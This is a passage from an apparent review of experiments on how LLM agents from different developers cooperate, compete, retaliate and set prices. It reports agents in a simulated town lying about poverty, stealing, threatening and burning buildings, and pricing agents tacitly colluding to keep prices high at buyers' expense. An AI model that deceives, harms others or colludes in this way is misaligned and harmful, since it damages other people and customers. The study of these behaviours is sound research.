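In the population of 30, the Qwen agent does just as badly, because all five of its partners run on Gemini and their group often fails. But a Gemini agent has the Qwen agent as a partner in only 5 of every 29 draws. In the other 24, it plays in an all-Gemini group and earns 20. Its average is (24 × 20 + 5 × 9.2) / 29, or about 18.1. The Qwen agent is now nearly 9 units behind, so it switches back almost at once and other agents rarely copy it.

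Gemini can also spread through a population of Qwen agents. When a lone Gemini agent joins 29 Qwen agents, nearly every group fails, and the Gemini agent earns 2.0 units while the Qwen agents earn about 2.2. Because this gap is small, each switch between models is close to random, and Gemini sometimes gains several agents by luck. Gemini agents then meet each other more often and complete more targets. When half of the population runs on Gemini, the payoffs from the mixed games imply an average of about 3.8 units for Gemini agents and 2.9 for Qwen agents. Huynh and colleagues estimate that one Gemini agent has a 7% chance of taking over the whole population, about twice the 3% expected from luck alone.

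Gemini becomes the favourite once the population is slightly larger than one group. This takes seven agents at a risk of 0.9 and eight at 0.5. With seven agents and a risk of 0.9, a Gemini agent avoids the lone Qwen agent one time in six, which lifts its average to 11.0 units, above Qwen's 9.5.

At a risk of 0.1, Qwen wins in both population sizes, because missing the target loses agents little on average and Qwen agents contribute slightly less. Qwen agents expect 19.5 units each, while agents in a group that contributed nothing would expect 36. Selection can't reach that outcome because none of the five models plays that way. Copying spreads the best strategy available, so the winner depends heavily on which models are included. Without Qwen, Luna wins the population of six at all three risk levels. Without Gemini, Luna wins the population of 30 at risks of 0.5 and 0.9.

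When Huynh and colleagues redrew the games at random, the same models won in at least 93% of the samples. The winners were not stable when agents gave little weight to earnings, and no model then held the population of six more than 34% of the time.

Huynh and colleagues assume that new models arrive rarely, so in their calculation the population nearly always consists of one model, and selection decides only which one. The assumption is common in evolutionary game theory, but it is a strong one for a market in which several developers release new models every few months. If it holds even roughly, users who copy each other's successes would turn a mixed population into a single-model one, and any safety benefit of diversity would be temporary. Which model spreads would also depend on how widely users compare results. A manager who ranks the agents within one team is in the same position as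 the population of six, and would tend to keep the agent that holds back. Comparing results across many teams would reveal the damage that agent does.

### Other tests of selection

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, test language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under selection. In their core design, 24 agents play each other in pairs. Four run on language models, two each from OpenAI and Google, and the other 20 follow ten classic programmed strategies, such as copying the partner's last move. A tournament lasts five phases. After each phase, each type's numbers grow or shrink with the square of its score relative to the average, and the population stays at 24. A type with two agents needs to score about 12% above average to gain a third.

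The study varied how likely a match was to end after each round, which changes whether cooperating or defecting earns more points. Against a partner that cooperates until it is betrayed and then defects for good, a player facing a 10% chance of ending earns about 29 points on average by cooperating and about 14 by defecting from the start. With a 75% chance, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5.3.

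Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as catastrophic in hostile environments. In a final tournament that added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude was even more forgiving than the OpenAI model but outperformed it head to head. The language models almost never died out. The exception was a tournament in which Gemini overwhelmed the OpenAI agents and all but one of its other rivals.

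Google's model won Payne and Alloui-Cros's 2025 prisoner's dilemma tournament by exploiting others, while a newer Google model won in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game by contributing exactly its fair share. The games reward different behaviour, since a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains at its partner's expense, but an agent that misses a payment in the collective-risk game can lose its own savings. The prompts also differed. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their agents to maximise their total score, while Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt includes no goal. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their core conditions only once, so luck in a few early matches could have shaped which agents multiplied. Most of their population was also made up of programmed strategies, so the tournament is better evidence about how each model plays than about how a mix of models evolves.

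*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses cultural evolution to model how users choose among strategies written by language models. Huynh and colleagues report that, in the paper's version of the collective-risk game, copying higher earners drove larger groups towards selfish play.

This result and the seemingly opposite one from the population of 30 could both be true, because the two studies enlarged different things. Huynh and colleagues added more groups of six, which gave agents more partners and more comparisons. Enlarging the group itself makes each player's payment a smaller part of the total, so players who hold back do themselves less visible harm.

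In the donor game, cooperation could also rise or fall because new agents make strategies more generous or more stingy when they rewrite them, even if earnings play no part. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition, without selection, to its own experiment to separate this effect from that of selection. Huynh and colleagues' calculation avoids the problem because its agents switch to another model and don't rewrite strategies.

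Selection can also act on groups. Huynh and colleagues report that in a 2026 study by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

The collective-risk payoffs suggest why this might happen. At a risk of 0.9, a Qwen agent earns slightly more than the five Gemini agents in its group, but the group averages 9.2 units per agent, compared with 20 in an all-Gemini group. A process that copied whole groups would favour the all-Gemini group by a wide margin, even if agents interacted only within their own group of six. Huynh and colleagues didn't simulate competition between groups, so this is only an inference from their payoffs.

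## Do agents act differently when their partners are other models?

Agents in the mixed groups often acted differently when their partners changed. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna paid less when grouped with a generous Grok agent. An agent might do this because the prompt names its partner's model, because it reacts to the partner's moves regardless of which model made them, or because it picks up the partner's habits and carries them into later games with others.

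Each of these effects needs its own test. To measure the effect of identity, an experimenter changes only the name in the prompt. To measure reaction, the experimenter hides the names and changes the partners. To test for an acquired habit, the experimenter gives the agent new partners and checks whether the behaviour lasts. The difference matters to anyone who runs agents, because hiding names would remove the effect of identity and a reaction should fade once the partner leaves, but a well-behaved agent that picked up a bad habit would remain a risk with new partners.

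### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of identity with a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, a player receives 10 points and chooses how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 to each player. Each player earns 16 points per round if both contribute everything and 10 if both contribute nothing.

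One study paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In half of the games, the prompt told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In the other half, the prompt falsely told each model that it was playing itself. GPT-4o, for example, was told that its partner was GPT-4o when it was actually Claude. The real partner was the same in both halves, so any difference in the first move had to come from the prompt. Each prompt also told the model to favour the group, told it to favour itself, or did neither, which gave nine combinations per pair. Each combination had 100 games with the name and 100 without.

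Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when the prompt named it as its own partner, averaged over the three instructions its partner could receive.

| Model | First study: favour the group | First: no instruction | First: favour itself | Second study: favour the group | Second: no instruction | Second: favour itself |
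|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first study, GPT-4o and Qwen3 contributed less under their own names when instructed to favour the group. GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen3 contributed more under their own names when instructed to favour themselves. For these three models, the gap was already 2 to 3 points in the first round, before any model had seen another's move, which is the study's best evidence that the prompt alone changed behaviour.

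The rise among the selfish players may be due to a missing instruction. Long and Teplica print two versions of the prompt for a selfish player told that it is playing itself. The shortened version in the main text includes an instruction to maximise its own payoff, but the full version in the appendix does not. If the models received the full version, the "selfish" players in the named games were not instructed to be selfish, and it would be no surprise that they gave more. The full prompts for the second study do include the instruction, and the rise disappears in that study.

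In the first study, a message before each round repeated the rules and the partner's name, and the models had to explain their reasoning before contributing. Claude sometimes took the repetition as a hint, and in one game it counted "the SEVENTH reminder". The second study also dropped the reminders and the explanations. The average size of the change, up or down, fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Long and Teplica call the differences in the second study slightly less pronounced, which understates the drop.

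Llama 4 was the exception in the first study, and it seems to have been reacting to Qwen3's moves. Its contributions changed little in the first round. Over the whole game, though, it gave 1.6 points less under its own name when Qwen3 was instructed to favour the group, and 2.3 points more when Qwen3 was instructed to favour itself. Llama 4 couldn't see those instructions, so they could affect it only through Qwen3's contributions. Qwen3 gave less in the first case and more in the second, and Llama 4 followed.

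In a third study, each model played with three copies of itself, so prompts that named its partners were accurate. When the prompt named their partners, Claude agents instructed to favour the group gave up to 2.5 points more per round, whereas they had given slightly less in the two-player games. Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 points more with the same instruction, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Either the larger group or the accurate name could have reversed Claude's response, and it isn't clear which did.

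These experiments can't show that models recognise each other, because the prompt named the partner and no model had to identify it from its play. Long and Teplica also never named a different model as the partner, so the results don't show whether agents trust other developers' models less than their own copies. The results do weaken the idea that a model will cooperate with a copy because it expects both to choose alike. An agent that reasoned this way would compare 16 points with 10 and contribute everything, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave less when they had the most reason to cooperate.

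### Reacting to what partners do

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that agents react to their partners. The study put GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, into groups of four, in every mix from four GPT-4o agents to four o1 agents. The prompts referred only to "three other participants" and reported after each round how many of them had contributed, so agents could respond to their partners' behaviour but not to their model names.

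In each of ten rounds, every agent receives 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The game doubles the contributions and splits them among the four agents. An agent that contributes gets back 50 of its own 100 points, so it loses 50 whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gains 100. Li and Shirado didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be, and they ran each type of group 100 times.

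Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. Earnings fell as the share of o1 agents rose. The two averages appear to be the group's total gain compared with every agent keeping all its points, because four agents that always contributed would gain 4 × 10 × 100 = 4,000. If so, GPT-4o agents contributed about 98% of the time in these groups and o1 agents about 19%, close to the 20% that Li and Shirado report for o1.

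Unlike the fishery, this game has no threshold. Each contribution adds the same 100 points however many others contribute, so a mixed group would score exactly its matched baseline if every agent behaved as it does among copies of itself. For two agents of each model, the baseline is a contribution rate of about 58%. The mixed groups started at 57.5% but ended below 50%, and both models changed their behaviour. GPT-4o agents contributed less over time, with the largest decline in groups with more o1 agents, while o1 agents contributed more than they did among copies of themselves. The two rates converged, but GPT-4o's fell by more than o1's rose.

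The payoffs in mixed groups gave GPT-4o agents a reason to contribute less. Suppose two GPT-4o agents contribute 95% of the time and two o1 agents 20%, as in the first round. The pool then pays every agent 115 points on average. Each GPT-4o agent keeps another 5, for a total of 120, and each o1 agent keeps another 80, for a total of 195. In a group of its own copies, a GPT-4o agent would earn 195 and an o1 agent 120. Joining the mixed group therefore swaps the two models' earnings until GPT-4o starts contributing less.

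The size of this effect depends on which models meet. Li and Shirado also ran a single-round version with other pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, while its reasoning version contributed in 2. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and in 93 with it. A group that mixed the two Claude settings would have little free-riding for its members to react to. Single-model results are also mixed on whether reasoning reduces cooperation, so the pattern with o1 may not hold for reasoning models in general.

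### The same small models in both kinds of group

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models both among their own copies and in a mixed group, so each model's behaviour can be compared between the two settings. The single-model groups had eight copies of one model, and the mixed group had two agents from each of the four. The agents start with $1.00 each and play 16 rounds on a network. An agent that cooperates pays 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour receives 10 cents. After each round, agents can add or drop connections.

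The agents started on three kinds of network: one with tight clusters and a few shortcuts, one in which a few agents have most of the connections, and one with random links. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated. The last row compares the matched baseline with the mixed group's actual rate.

| Model | Clustered: own copies | Clustered: mixed | Hubs: own copies | Hubs: mixed | Random: own copies | Random: mixed |
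|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 86 | 87 |
| Mistral | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma3 | 19 | 44 | 47 | 53 | 76 | 81 |
| Phi3 | 32 | 28 | 40 | 31 | 43 | 37 |
| All four | 63 | 66 | 72 | 70 | 76 | 76 |

Mixing models barely changed the group's cooperation rate. It was 3 points above the baseline on the clustered network, 2 points below on the hub network and equal on the random one. Most individual models' rates also changed little. Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time in every setting, even with Phi3 agents that usually didn't, and it never stopped cooperating with them as GPT-4o did with o1. Phi3 cooperated slightly less in the mixed group on all three networks.

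The one large change was in Gemma3, whose cooperation rose from 19% to 44% on the clustered network. It may have responded to generous partners, but some of the rise may have been due to its budget. An agent that can't afford to pay all its neighbours has to defect. With six neighbours, cooperation costs 30 cents a round, so an agent that receives nothing runs out of money after three rounds. In the mixed group, the Llama3 and Mistral agents kept giving money away, so a Gemma3 agent could keep paying.

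Fardnia and colleagues average over several runs but report neither the number of runs nor error bars, so changes of a few points may be noise. All four models are small and free to run. The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect than the mix of models, with an instruction to maximise society's wealth raising cooperation from 65% to 93%. Still, the results are a useful check on Li and Shirado's. Whether the behaviour of agents in a mixed group converges seems to depend on whether they react to one another at all.

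### Partners who keep changing

If agents respond to each other's moves, it should matter whether they meet the same partner again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated play with the same partner to several alternatives. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points.

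In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. As in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer matches, a selfish agent earns more by cooperating with a partner that punishes betrayal. Here it averages 10 points if it always cooperates and 7 if it always defects.

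Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can also last when agents meet a new partner every round, as long as they can see enough of each other's records. The reasoning is the same, except that strangers must do the punishing. In the experiments, the agents did much worse with changing partners. The table gives average scores over the four games, where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after a calculation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

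| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partner every round, with the records of its past partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The score fell from 0.59 to 0.32 because agents no longer met the partner they had just helped or cheated. Added diversity doesn't explain the drop, since the changing partners came from the same six models as before. Both scores have wide ranges, about ±0.14, because results differed a lot between the four games.

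Reputation failed partly because a good record did little to help an agent. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the round before, but in the reputation games they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Agents other than the Gemini models also refused to contribute in the first round of the public goods game 50% to 100% of the time, so later partners saw a bad record. The agents don't seem to have weighed the future much either, because in the prisoner's dilemma with reputation they cooperated more when another round was less likely.

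In CoopEval, the average score was lower when agents were shown the records of past partners than when they weren't, but the two scores are close enough that chance could explain the difference. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, a longer trace of past gifts helped Claude and Gemini groups. A longer record may be harder to use when its entries come from several models that behave differently.

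Mediators and contracts work without trust between the agents. A mediator is a program to which an agent can hand over its move. It might cooperate for both agents if both hand over their moves, and defect on behalf of the one that did if only one does. An agent that uses this mediator never does worse than one that defects. A contract changes the payoffs, for example by requiring anyone who defects to give the other agent 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector brings 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point for also defecting. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

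The agents had to write the mediators and contracts themselves, then vote on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough to get the whole group to cooperate. Weaker models had more trouble using the chosen mediator or contract than agreeing to it. GPT-4o often failed to hand over its move to the mediator and scored 0.24 with mediators, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

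In CoopEval, selection raised cooperation to almost 100% when agents had repeated partners, mediators or contracts. These rules let cooperative agents protect themselves, and models that handled the rules badly became less common. Without such rules, selection removed what little cooperation there was. By contrast, Huynh and colleagues found that selection within a single group favoured Qwen, which caused groups to miss their target.

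CoopEval provides less evidence on whether models treat other models differently from copies of themselves. Its average scores combine games between copies of one model with games between different models, so they don't show whether mixing models lowers scores. They do show that agents from several developers can cooperate even when each pursues its own points, if they keep the same partner or the rules make defection unprofitable.

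### Do agents pick up each other's habits?

The best-known claim that agents act differently when their partners are other models comes from a simulated town. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Their employer, Emergence AI, sells software for AI agents. The agents in the town have roles such as conflict mediator or risk researcher, and they talk, write blog posts, vote on laws and trade credits. They need credits to restore their energy, and they die if it runs out. They can also punch each other, steal credits and burn buildings, although the prompts and tool descriptions call these acts crimes.

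Four of the towns had a single model each, and the fifth had a mix. The table compares the rates at which agents in each town broke the rules against violence, theft and arson.

| Model | Seats in the mixed town | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
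| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived, compared with a matched baseline of five. The town's violation rate, weighted by seats, was about 1.5 per 100 actions, half the baseline of 3.0. Each figure comes from one run.

Akkil and colleagues call what happened normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Their main example is Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town. In the Claude town, the agent in Kade's role committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the public library, twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

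Kade acted against the agent that had harmed it, on one day, and then stopped, which is evidence of a reaction but hardly of a habit. An agent that had adopted its neighbours' behaviour would probably have stolen from others too, or set fires. Yet Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the project, presents the case as evidence that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. It also refers to Claude agents in the plural, though the figures of Akkil and colleagues show violations by only one.

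The data on lying point the other way. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to find possible lies, then checked them against the town's records. In the all-Claude town, they confirmed 18 false claims of poverty, in which an agent begged for credits while it still had some. These came from only a few episodes, since the same false plea sent to five agents counts as five claims. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 lies, most by Gemini agents and none by the two Claude agents, even though other agents around them lied.

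Grok's behaviour changed the most, with a tenfold drop in its violation rate. Akkil and colleagues suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But they use the same town to argue that violent neighbours corrupted Kade, so drift could explain a change in either direction. Retaliation seems a simpler explanation. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, the second punched back at once, and thefts and threats followed within 90 minutes. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the day, and all ten were dead within four days. With only three Grok agents in the mixed town, a chain of retaliation had fewer agents to spread through.

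Even agents running the same model in the same town behaved very differently. Flora and Mira, two of the three Gemini agents, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed town. Anchor, the third, committed three, although its assigned role was to create conflict, physically if necessary. Every agent's prompt also included a statement that it could gain influence by punching others, followed shortly by a warning that violence was a crime. Some of the violence may therefore reflect how each model weighed these instructions.

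There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern was stable, but they show only one representative run per town and say that specific values vary. Emergence AI counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, not 237. Akkil and colleagues report 28 fires for Flora in one part of their paper and 56 in another. They suggest that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents became more restrained, but Emergence AI notes that it levelled off when seven of the agents died. The company also has a commercial reason to stress that individual models can't be trusted in a mixed population, and its account ends with a call for formally verified safety systems.

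The mixed town is more diverse than the Claude town, but it also contains three Gemini agents, and Gemini was the most violent model by rate, so the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. Kade might have retaliated just as readily against a violent Claude agent. A fairer test of diversity would compare mixed towns with different members, including one with no Gemini agents, and move the models between roles.

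### Which effects have evidence behind them

By far the most evidence is for agents reacting to how their partners behave. GPT-4o gave less as its o1 partners free-rode, Llama 4 followed Qwen3's contributions, and Kade retaliated against the agent that burned its home. In the mixed fishery, a weaker model cut its catch after its DeepSeek partners objected. But how strongly models react varies. Mistral kept cooperating with partners that rarely cooperated in return, while the models in Huynh and colleagues' game responded to their partners far more than to the risk of losing everything. A mixed group's result will therefore depend on whether its least cooperative members make the others less cooperative or learn to cooperate with them.

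There is some evidence that agents respond to their partner's identity. A name in the prompt changed contributions before agents had seen any moves, but the effect shrank by about three-quarters when the wording changed, and the name did not consistently raise or lower contributions. No agent in these experiments was told that its partner was a particular rival's model, which is the case that matters most for agents from competing firms.

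No experiment here shows that agents pick up lasting habits. Unless somebody retrains the model, an agent could carry a habit into a new group only through the notes and history that a program adds to its prompt. Emergence AI could easily test whether this happens by moving one copy of Kade to the all-Claude town with its diary and memories of the mixed town intact, and a second copy with the memories wiped. If only the first copy then stole from neighbours who had done it no harm, it would have brought a habit with it.

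## Does mixing models break collusion?

Pricing games are the nearest test of the collusion side of the collusion-versus-conflict tradeoff, because agents that cooperate in them do so at their customers' expense. If mixing models makes cooperation harder in general, it should also lower prices. Mixing has sometimes lowered prices in experiments so far, but the result depends on which sellers compete with each other and on whether one measures the sellers' profits or the buyers' costs.

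### The pricing game

The two main studies use the same market, which economists first built to test simpler pricing programs. Each seller offers one product that costs 1 unit to make, and all sellers set their prices at the same time in every round. Buyers choose one of the products or buy nothing. A product's pull on buyers depends on its price *p*:

*A* = e^((2 − *p*) / 0.25)

Seller 1's share of the buyers is its pull divided by the total pull in the market, where the extra 1 stands for buying nothing:

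*q*₁ = *A*₁ / (1 + *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₙ)

A price cut of 0.25 multiplies a seller's pull on customers by about 2.7, so a cheaper seller wins many of them but not all. Seller 1's profit per round is (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁.

At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. With four sellers, this price is 1.33, and each earns 0.0815 per round. The monopoly price, which a single owner of all four products would charge, is 2.05, and it earns each seller 0.2011. When all four charge the same price above the competitive one, a seller can earn more in that round by undercutting the others. If all four charge 2.05 and one cuts to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. The others can cut their own prices in the next round, and this threat can keep prices high even if the sellers never exchange messages.

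The collusion index shows how much of the possible gain from high prices the sellers captured:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. For example, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned a total of 0.706 per round, or 0.1765 each. Their index is (0.1765 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815) = 0.79, which means their profit was 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

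A low index doesn't always mean low prices. If all four sellers charge 3.00, only about 7% of buyers buy anything, each seller earns 0.034, and the index is −0.40, below its competitive value of 0. Buyers are then worse off than under a monopoly.

### Sellers that differ in patience, information or size

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests pairs of sellers that differ in one respect at a time. Most of its sellers run on a 32-billion-parameter open reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen. Each agent sees up to 100 past rounds, including its rival's prices, but not the demand formula. Each pairing has ten runs, and a run ends when the two prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

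The prompt sets each seller's patience through a discount factor, which is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this round's. The factor is 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for myopic sellers, who therefore value only the current round's profit.

The demand formula shows why this should make a difference. If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 0.327 per round. A seller that cuts to 1.61 earns 0.364 in that round, a gain of 0.037. If its rival then charges the competitive price in every later round, the seller earns at most 0.223 per round, 0.104 less than before the cut. With a factor of 0.95, these losses are worth 19 × 0.104, or about 2.0, which is more than fifty times the gain, and with a factor of 0 they are worth nothing.

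Two patient sellers settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, with a collusion index of about 0.91. Two myopic sellers settled at 1.47. A patient seller and a myopic seller settled at 1.62, 10% above the competitive price. The paper concludes that differences in patience weaken collusion.

But the matched baseline for the mixed pair is the average of the two same-type pairs, (1.80 + 1.47) / 2 = 1.64, which is almost what the mixed pair charged. Replacing one patient seller with a myopic one lowered the price about as much as expected if each seller counted equally, so mixing the types had no visible effect of its own. In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, the mixed pair charged 2.00, more than its baseline of 1.68. That baseline is the average of 2.31 for two patient sellers and 1.05 for two myopic ones.

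The information test has no such baseline, because nobody tested two uninformed sellers. When one of two patient sellers couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run the paper describes in detail, the uninformed seller stayed at 1.60 whatever happened, and the informed one tried higher prices, got no response and settled at 1.55, just below its rival. The drop could come from the difference between the sellers or simply from one of them knowing less. The paper's theory supports the second explanation. It predicts that a seller has more incentive to undercut when its rival is less likely to notice, so two uninformed sellers would find it at least as hard to collude as a mixed pair.

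Replacing one of two 32-billion-parameter models with a 14-billion-parameter version made little difference to the price, which settled at 1.78 instead of 1.80, but the pair took 458 rounds on average to settle instead of 195. The evidence that unequal size helps, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following, comes from a single run and the reasoning the agents wrote. In that run, the large model kept its price around 1.82 while the small one tried other prices and gradually moved towards it. Once the small model had committed to a range of 1.80 to 1.85, the large one dropped to 1.75 and became the cheaper seller. Two small models were not tested together. Both versions came from the same developer, so these results are weak evidence about models with different training.

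The most disruptive partner was a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error, recording how profitable each price has been in each situation. A language model paired with one never reached a stable price within 1,000 rounds. The language model tried to keep prices steady while the program jumped between them. The paper gives their price as 2% above the competitive level if the program had finished learning and 8% if it was still learning. These figures use the lower of the two prices in the last round, whereas the figures for pairs that settled are averages, so the gap between the two kinds of pair looks somewhat larger than it was.

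### Models from four developers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested what happens when competing sellers use models from different developers. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, each from its developer's cheapest tier and set to reason as little as possible. Every market had four sellers. Four markets used a single model, six had two sellers from each of two models, and one had all four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The agents were prompted to maximise long-run profit and could see the last 20 rounds, including everyone's prices. They couldn't communicate, but each kept a short plan and a short lesson from one round to the next.

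Over the last 50 rounds, the collusion index was 0.79 in Claude's own markets, 0.72 in Gemini's, 0.24 in DeepSeek's and −0.15 in GPT-5 Nano's. GPT-5 Nano sellers charged an average price of 2.62, well above the monopoly price, so their negative index does not mean that they competed. Their average price also kept drifting.

The table compares each mix with its matched baseline. Lee computes the baselines for the collusion index, while the baselines for the buyers' index are averages of Lee's figures for the single-model markets. The buyers' index measures how well off buyers are, from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price.

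| Market | Collusion index: baseline | Collusion index: mixed | Buyers' index: baseline | Buyers' index: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 Nano | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT-5 Nano | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
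| GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

Mixing had no consistent effect on profit. Three mixes were above their baselines and four below. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. The three pairs with Gemini did better than their baselines, and the pairs that combined Claude with DeepSeek or GPT-5 Nano did worse. Lee concludes that the effect of mixing depends on which models are in the market. The individual results are weak evidence for this, because none of them is significant in Lee's main test after correcting for seven comparisons. The Gemini and GPT-5 Nano pair was below its baseline in the first ten runs and above it in the next ten. The most reliable result is the drop in the market with all four models, which was nearly the same size in both batches of runs.

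The table shows that buyers did better than the baseline in six mixes and about the same in the seventh, though Lee doesn't make this comparison. The buyers' index averages 0.55 over all seven mixes, against a baseline of 0.17.

Most of this gain came from GPT-5 Nano charging less when it faced other models. Its average price was 2.62 among its own copies and 1.60 when it shared a market with Claude. The lower price doesn't necessarily mean it colluded less, because its old price was above the monopoly level and hurt its own profit too. In the three pairs without GPT-5 Nano, buyers gained much less, with an average index of 0.33 against a baseline of 0.26. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from Claude and DeepSeek.

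Less overpricing also explains part of the rise from 0.76 to 0.92 in the most profitable mix, Gemini with Claude. Prices got stuck well above the monopoly level in 4 of 20 runs of Gemini-only markets, but in only one run when Gemini shared the market with Claude. Cutting prices from that level benefits both sellers and buyers, so sellers' profits could rise while buyers were hardly worse off.

### Who raises the price and who profits

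Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average and GPT-5 Nano at 1.87. Prices usually fell for about the first 30 rounds, and then Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Lee attributes Gemini's effect to its high opening price and to the high level at which its prices stop falling. The second seems more important, because DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, but its own markets ended at an average price of 1.51 and Claude's at 1.91. In the first 30 rounds, DeepSeek answered a new undercut with a cut of its own 63% of the time, against 54% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, and it kept adjusting its prices long after those two had nearly stopped.

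When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept the price up but DeepSeek earned more from it. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and those six cents were enough to give the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Sharing the market raised DeepSeek's index from the 0.24 it had among its own copies and lowered Gemini's from its usual 0.72. The generous Grok agent that rescued groups of Qwen agents in Huynh and colleagues' game was in a similar position to Gemini.

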